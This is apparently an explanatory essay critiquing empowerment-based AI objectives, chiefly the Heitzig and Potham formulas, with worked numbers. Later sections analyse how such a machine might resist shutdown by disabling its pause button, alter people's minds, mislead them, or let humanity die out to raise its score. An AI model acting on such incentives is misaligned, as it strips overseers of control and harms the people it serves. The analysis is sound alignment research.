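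Another commenter asked what such an AI would do if someone who had lived happily for 500 years decided to die. Cannell answered that an AI devoted to that one person would oppose the decision, though one that served all of humanity might tolerate it. He later argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, since most suicidal people would rather stop suffering than die. That reason does not apply to the person in the question, who is not suffering. Still, the goal of maximizing people's options does protect human life, because death leaves a person with none.

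It protects human character much less. One commenter worried that the AI would brainwash people into being hungrier for power. Cannell thinks the AI could make people rich more efficiently by doing the work itself, but concedes that human minds might eventually become the limit on human power. The AI would then have reason to change them, and Cannell expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest. This is reassuring only to someone who already agrees that people should want more power in the long run.

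A more basic flaw is that ordinary empowerment can give a person enormous influence but no way to get anything they want. A commenter imagines an AI that forces someone to sit in front of a box, which encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe.

### Counting the goals within a person's reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the encrypting box by counting the goals that people can actually attain. They revised their formulas in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026. There, a goal $g$ is any set of states that someone might want to bring about. Person $h$'s ability to attain it from state $s$ is

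$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g\\[2pt] \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. If the world ends before the goal comes about, $C$ is zero. The average $\mathbb{E}$ allows for how the machine will act, how other people will act, and how this person would really go about pursuing $g$, mistakes included. The machine does not try to guess which goal the person has. It counts all of them:

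$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals has power $I_h$ of $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$, usually set to 2, favours reliable options. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, with a different prize for each of the four results. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit, because the person controls which coin is tossed. But the person can get any given prize with a probability of at most 50 percent, so the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and $I_h$ is 0 bits.

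Heitzig and Potham derive the form of $I_h$ from conditions they want it to meet. For instance, a goal that nobody can reach should add nothing, and a person's power over two unrelated matters should add up. The form of $C$ is the simplest one that meets their requirements.

The measure deals with some of the complaints about unwanted options. If people make mistakes when they have too much to choose from, a machine that can offer any number of options will stop at roughly $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ describes how reliably the person picks the intended one. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the machine offers about six options, and the person picks the right one about 60 percent of the time. The machine also sometimes asks for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case it was a mistake. According to the 2026 paper, a designer could also use human power as a limit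 instead of a goal. The machine would then do what its user asked unless this reduced people's long-term power overall.

However, the 2026 formula can give someone who is led around the same score as someone who chooses where to go. Suppose that every state counts as a possible goal, as in one of the paper's versions. Someone who can walk into any one of eight rooms and stay there has 3.17 bits, counting the starting point as a ninth goal. A prisoner whom guards march through the same eight rooms in a fixed order also has 3.17 bits if the discount factor is close to 1, because the prisoner is certain to reach each room. The 2025 version avoids this if every possible course of events fulfils exactly one goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest there.

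### Why the formula penalizes inequality

The machine combines everybody's power at a given moment into one score:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A person with little power adds a lot to the sum, which lowers the score, and a person with unlimited power adds nothing. The number $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. Heitzig and Potham chose this form because their main worry is disempowerment. They require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raise the score, and that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

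With $\xi = 1$, the machine cannot raise its score by taking away one person's last choice between two things, no matter how many options it gives one other person who had the same choice, but it can by giving enough options to two such people. For example, if three people have one bit each, and one drops to zero while the others rise to three bits, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, which improves the score.

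Such trades become easier in a large population. If eight billion people had 20 bits each, giving one more bit to everyone else would make up for reducing about 3,800 people to zero bits. A higher $\xi$ prevents this, but $\xi$ would have to be about 33 to guarantee that no gain to the rest of humanity could outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. The machine would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the fewest options, who might be a patient in a coma.

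### Later years and cautious choices

The machine's long-term score adds up all the moments from now on:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right],\qquad D=\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,j}\;2^{-\eta P(s_{t+j})}$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $j$ counts the steps after it, and $\gamma_r$ is the machine's own discount factor. The total $D$ is large when people have little power, now or later, and a large $D$ lowers the score. A positive $\eta$ penalizes periods of low human power, even if other periods make up for them on average, and a positive $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty. People who do not exist yet count once they are born, but they count for less the later that is. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of one year, human power a century from now counts 37 percent as much as human power today, and human power five centuries from now counts less than 1 percent as much.

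The machine does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses at random, with odds that favour better actions:

$$\Pr(a \mid s)\;\propto\; 2^{\,\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the machine's expected long-term score after action $a$, in bits, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it prefers high scores. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization. They expect their measure to miss something important about power, and they fear a machine pushing the score as high as possible would sacrifice whatever the measure left out.

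Softness helps only against small errors. With $\beta_r = 5$, the setting in their experiment, the machine is 32 times as likely to choose an action it rates one bit higher than the alternative. If it wrongly rates a disastrous action ten bits higher, it is about a quadrillion times as likely to choose that action.

The experiment used a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated person from a goal that the robot did not know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person on the grid, the experiment could not test how the formula shares power among people.

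### Births, deaths and altered minds

Whether this machine would keep people alive depends on whether the sum over people includes the dead, which the formulas don't specify. The table gives the score $P$ for eight people with 3 bits each and $\xi = 1$, assuming a dead person has 0 bits.

| | The dead stay in the sum | Only the living are in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0 |
| One person dies | −0.91 | 0.19 |
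| Everyone dies | −3 | Infinite |

If the sum drops people when they die, the machine gets its best possible score by letting humanity die out. Keeping the dead in the sum removes that incentive, but only if the dead score low. By the reasoning that gave the marched prisoner 3.17 bits, a dead person could get credit for everything the world went through afterwards.

The birth of a ninth person with 3 bits would lower the score from 0 to −0.17, so the machine has a reason to prevent it unless the newcomer would add enough to other people's power. If the sum included possible people from the start, at 0 bits until birth, the machine would instead have a reason to bring them all into existence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works with a fixed set of people and acknowledges that population ethics and who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties on a large scale.

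The machine cannot raise its score by filling the world with copies of people, as it could if it simply added up everyone's bits. Cannell writes that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction, and that one serving humanity would plausibly want people to move their minds onto computers and the biological population to shrink. Whether that would preserve humans depends on whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original.

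Heitzig and Potham's machine could also raise its score by teaching people or altering their brains, because the score rises when people become better at achieving whatever goals they set. The score counts every possible goal equally, so the machine has no reason to protect the goals people actually have.

### Guardians that are hard to switch off

Heitzig and Potham find that their machine would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would end its help for good. How much pausing it would allow depends on how useful it is. Suppose that having a pause button is worth one bit to a person, that the machine's help is worth $d$ bits whenever it is running, and that the person would keep it paused for a fraction $p$ of the time. If $\xi\eta = 1$, their definitions imply that the machine leaves the button working only if

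$$\gamma_r\, p\,(2^{d}-1) < 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a machine accepts being off about 14 percent of the time if its help is worth 3 bits, but only about 0.1 percent if its help is worth 10 bits. The 2026 paper gives about 9 percent for the 10-bit case, but its appendix raises the number of bits to a power, whereas its definitions raise 2 to the power of the bits. A superintelligence's help could be worth far more than 10 bits, so the superintelligence would probably disable the button.

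People would then have many options but no control over the machine that provided them. The machine might also gain power in other ways. Heitzig and Potham give the example of research results that it shares with everyone but only it can understand. They also warn that it might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate. The 2026 paper counters that a machine's growing power may not be a problem as long as people's power grows with it. But the score measures what people can attain with the machine's help, and gives little indication of what they could do if that help stopped.

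All these proposals also depend on the machine correctly judging what people can do. Salge and Polani's robot has to recognize a human and work out what that human can sense and do. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a machine that counted every possible sequence as an option would treat everyone as already rich, just as the locked safe counted as open. Heitzig and Potham avoid this mistake by modelling how people really behave, but they worry that training could produce a convenient, inaccurate model. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

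They do suggest a partial remedy for dependence. The designers could make the machine plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into a machine that minimizes human power. This would give it a reason to teach people to manage without it and to leave them able to stop it. The assumed chance would have to be high enough to outweigh what people lose whenever they switch the machine off, and that loss grows as the machine becomes more useful.
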